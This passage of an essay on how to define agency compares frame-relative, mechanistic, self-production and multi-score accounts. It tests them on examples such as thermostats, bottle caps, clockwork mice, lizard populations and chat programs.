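Physicists don't treat all frames alike either, since the laws of motion are simplest in frames that aren't accelerating. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames for judging agency might similarly be chosen by how useful they are for predicting or explaining behaviour, though they don't develop the idea.

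This would help with the bottle cap. A frame that gives the cap eight possible positions raises its P(agent) to 99.9%, but doesn't let anyone predict more about the cap than they could from its shape. It would help less with the thermostat, where different people need different frames. A householder predicting what will happen after the window has been open needs to consider only the room and its heating, while someone forecasting next year's products needs to include the designers. They can get opposite verdicts on the adaptation test without either making a mistake.

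Other recent work also restricts the frames. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns irreversible information processing into goal-directed physical work. The measure is relative to a chosen level of detail and an "admissible" boundary, so an investigator can't draw the boundary just anywhere. *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation* (2025) calls intentionality "a relative property, like a potential". The comparison suggests a modest reading of relativity, because the choice of zero point for a potential doesn't affect the differences between points.

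A footnote in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* takes the opposing view that if agency depends on an observer's frame, it belongs to the perspective and can't be an objective feature of the system. Velocity is a good counterexample, because it depends on a frame, yet a passenger's velocity relative to the ground is an objective physical fact.

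The paper's own proposal also seems to require a frame. It sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems pass information through without changing its kind, Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule, and Class III systems have rules that change as a result of their own past activity. Only Class III systems can be agents. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but a bang-bang controller switches between fully on and fully off, so the same device seems to belong to both classes. The definition of Class II also includes threshold rules, which every on/off thermostat uses.

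This inconsistency doesn't affect the verdict, since a thermostat fails in either class. But the line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as the rule, as it did for the thermostat with the relay, and an observer has to decide that before classifying a system.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard go further than Abel and colleagues. They think such measures show only how well a model fits a system, so they accept that several accounts of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They also warn that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it.

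The evidence supports their point about fit better than it supports the warning. An investigator chooses the model, but how well it fits also depends on the system, and two people who use the same model on the same data should get the same answer. If a mouse moves at random, an investigator who wants to find a desire for cheese in it will get a score of zero, however long they look.

Their position is also milder than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the measures may be useful as long as researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. They propose putting systems in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the goals are. But this approach still requires choosing a goal, because someone has to decide what a system is persisting in.

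### A fact about the workings

Daniel Filan, who published the bottle cap example, holds that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, and that no current definition captures it. If he is right, the dispute over frames is a sign that researchers have been studying the wrong thing. They could find out whether a system is an agent by examining its internal workings, without observing its behavior.

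Judging agency by mechanism would have a practical advantage. To show from its behaviour that the clockwork mouse isn't an agent, an investigator has to think of moving the cheese and then give the mouse time to learn. Anyone who looks inside can see at once that the gears allow only right turns. But the gears are informative because they show how the mouse would behave in circumstances it hasn't met yet, which the adaptation test also measures. The example therefore supports using the mechanism as good evidence of agency, but not defining agency by it.

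To choose between these two, we need systems that work differently but would behave alike in every possible circumstance. The go player who has memorised replies would qualify only if the replies covered every possible set of rules, because otherwise a change in the rules would expose the difference. Someone who thinks agency is a fact about the workings could still say that only the other player, who thinks, is an agent, but the three tests of behaviour would have to treat the two players alike. No such memory could exist in practice, so the disagreement may matter less than it seems.

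Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections to looking for goals inside a system. Systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so there may be no single mechanism to look for. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An investigator who examined the mouse would find that it was looking for something yellow, but would have to examine its surroundings to learn that the yellow things are cheese.

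Rajcic and Søgaard tested the first objection by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than guessing. They conclude that the networks don't directly encode their goals, which seems too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if two groups of networks behave differently, the weights must contain the difference in some form. The experiment shows that the difference can be hard to read, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the second program's limits may explain the result.

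#### Systems that draw their own boundary

Biologists can avoid choosing a system's boundary by looking for systems that make their own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) observes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms governing their persistence have different origins. It objects to calling a system an agent whenever an observer can identify a state the system seems to prefer. Requiring a mathematical description of the system's steady state can't solve this problem, because pendulums and candles may have such descriptions too. The paper instead builds on a model of organisms as systems that fabricate and assemble their own parts.

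If a system produces its own boundary and norms, the investigator does not have to choose them. A cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas people built the thermostat and set its dial. The thermostat and the bottle cap would clearly fail a test that required a system to produce its own boundary and norms, and running water would fail too.

Requiring an agent to produce and maintain itself also seems to exclude any machine that people have built and given a goal. A chess program doesn't build itself or maintain its own hardware, but it is hard to predict its moves without supposing that it wants to win. A theory of agency that excludes the program needs another word for what the program has in common with a human player. Self-production may be what matters for biology, but Dennett asked a different question, which was whether treating a system as having beliefs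 and goals helps us predict what it does.

### Several scores instead of one

Another response is to stop looking for a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's account of goal-directedness, which lists six properties: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. They say that Ngo means "agent" in a much stronger sense than they do, and that each property is open to interpretation.

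Even a single property, such as robustness, may have several dimensions. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* doubts that optimising systems have one intuitive measure of robustness. Its example is a "glider gun" in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The gun is a pattern that keeps producing smaller moving patterns called gliders. An investigator could flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 steps, and count the gliders. The result would be a long list of effects, and the definition of an optimising system gives no rule for combining them.

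*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no empirical results, develops this approach furthest. It gives each system an "agency signature", a row of scores for separate elements, with 1 for an element that is fully present, ½ for one that is partial or implicit, and 0 for one that is absent. Nine of the elements apply to every kind of agent. To count as an agent, a system must score at least ½ on each of five of these nine: standing intent, perception, appraisal of significance, selection within constraints, and feedback with revision.

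The thermostat scores 2 out of 9, or 22%. It fails the minimum because it has no appraisal of significance, which requires a system to interpret its input in the light of something it retains, such as a memory or an expected consequence, and to weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. According to the paper, the thermostat does neither when it compares the temperature with a stored setting.

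The thermostat and a rule that runs on a schedule both score 22%, although only the thermostat senses the effects of its actions. That difference shows up in the separate scores but not in the totals. Two kinds of chat program raise a similar problem. One without lasting memory scores 33% and doesn't count as an agent, while one with tools and memory across conversations scores 39% and does. They differ by half a point out of nine, which changes the verdict only because it is for appraisal.

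This approach doesn't avoid the old dispute, because someone still has to judge whether a borderline system appraises significance. Many modern thermostats respond more strongly when an error is larger or has built up over time. Such a thermostat arguably retains something relevant and weighs how much the present situation matters. A defender of the paper would probably reply that this is only a more complicated fixed rule, but a sceptic could say the same about the chat program.

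*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also grades systems on several dimensions. It describes the thermostat as reactive and without its own model of how actions lead to outcomes, since that model is implicit in the design. This helps explain why the designers make such a difference to the adaptation test.

Separate scores are still the best way to describe the five cases. A heated room returns to its target but can't develop a new rule when its heater becomes a cooler. Natural selection produces new traits when conditions change, but some populations keep cycling and never settle at a target. There is no need to decide which is more of an agent. People who need a single answer, for example to decide whether a rule about agents covers a product, will have to choose how to weigh the scores for that purpose.

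### Is agency a natural abstraction?

A natural abstraction is a concept that different observers would converge on because the world makes it useful. "Tree" is a plausible example, since people with different languages and interests would probably all find a word for trees useful. Some researchers, including John Wentworth, hope that many of the concepts people use are natural abstractions. If agency is one, attempts to define it should eventually produce roughly the same definition.

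The table at the start of this section is evidence against this. Five careful attempts agree about the mouse and disagree, at least in some set-ups, about everything else. Definitions also seem to depend on the interests of the people who write them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* compares several fields and finds that some biologists treat agency as self-maintenance, while some accounts in artificial intelligence include thermostats. It prefers a conception based on deliberation with a model of the world, because that is what matters in debates about free will.

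*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) reviews a similar history within computer science. In one definition from 1999, an agent takes in sensory input and produces actions that affect its environment, usually without end. A thermostat and its boiler fit this definition. The paper offers a practical vocabulary for evaluating AI systems and doesn't try to settle what agency is.

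People who think agency is a natural concept can answer that most natural categories have vague edges. Some hills are hard to classify, but that is no reason to doubt that mountains exist. They can also point out that the tests agree on the clear cases, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests' designers had those cases in mind.

Better evidence comes from people who started with different problems and reached similar answers. Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches one by Scott Garrabrant, who describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. A reviewer of Flint's essay proposed learning as the mark of an agent. The attempt to distinguish an ordinary bottle cap from a superintelligent one led to a count of the circumstances that call for different responses. The hierarchy of information processing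 requires rules that change. All of these connect agency to adaptation, though not to exactly the same kind. For example, a machine that reversed its rule after every hundred operations would have a rule that changed with its own activity, but the change would not depend on what its actions achieved.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) also reports some consistency between earlier definitions and its own, which comes from active inference, a theory in which organisms act to keep uncertainty low. The paper describes an agent as trying to make many next states possible while keeping the result of each action predictable. The uncertainty about the next state, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, gives the number of bits that an action carries about the next state. A mouse that chooses equally often between two squares,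 and always reaches the one it chose, gets 1 bit. So does a thermostat that turns the heater on half the time, if the room reliably warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off. A bottle cap with one position gets zero. This part of the measure gives the thermostat and the mouse the same score, so any convergence with the adaptation test is incomplete.

#### What would count as evidence

The history of temperature shows how to tell a concept with a vague edge from a confused one. In the eighteenth century, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer calibrated to agree at two fixed points could differ by several degrees in between. They still ranked things in the same order, because warming a bath raised both readings. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and the thermometers disagreed because the two liquids expand differently.

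If agency is a single property that comes in degrees, like temperature, the tests should mostly agree on which of two systems is more of an agent, and disagree on how much more or on how much agency a system needs to count as an agent. If "agency" covers several separate properties, different tests should rank some pairs of systems in opposite orders, even when everyone agrees on each system's boundary and goal.

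Two tests of agency can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of systems. A room with a working thermostat passes Flint's test, while a population of lizards that cycles through three throat colours fails it. The room fails the adaptation test, but selection among the lizards probably passes it, since orange throats would die out if they stopped winning territory. The two tests therefore can't both be rough measures of a single quantity called agency.

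There could still be two natural concepts, one for returning to a target and another for changing in response to consequences. Fixing the goal removed much of the disagreement about water and about Scarf's prices, as we would expect if the tests measured something real about how a system relates to a particular goal. A fairer trial would use systems that none of the designers had considered, and would settle the boundary, the default and the goal before anyone calculated a score. If tests of the same property then ranked those systems in nearly the same order, that would be good evidence for a natural concept. If the ranking still depended on who had designed the test, that would suggest that the word "agent" mainly reflects what each designer wanted to know.
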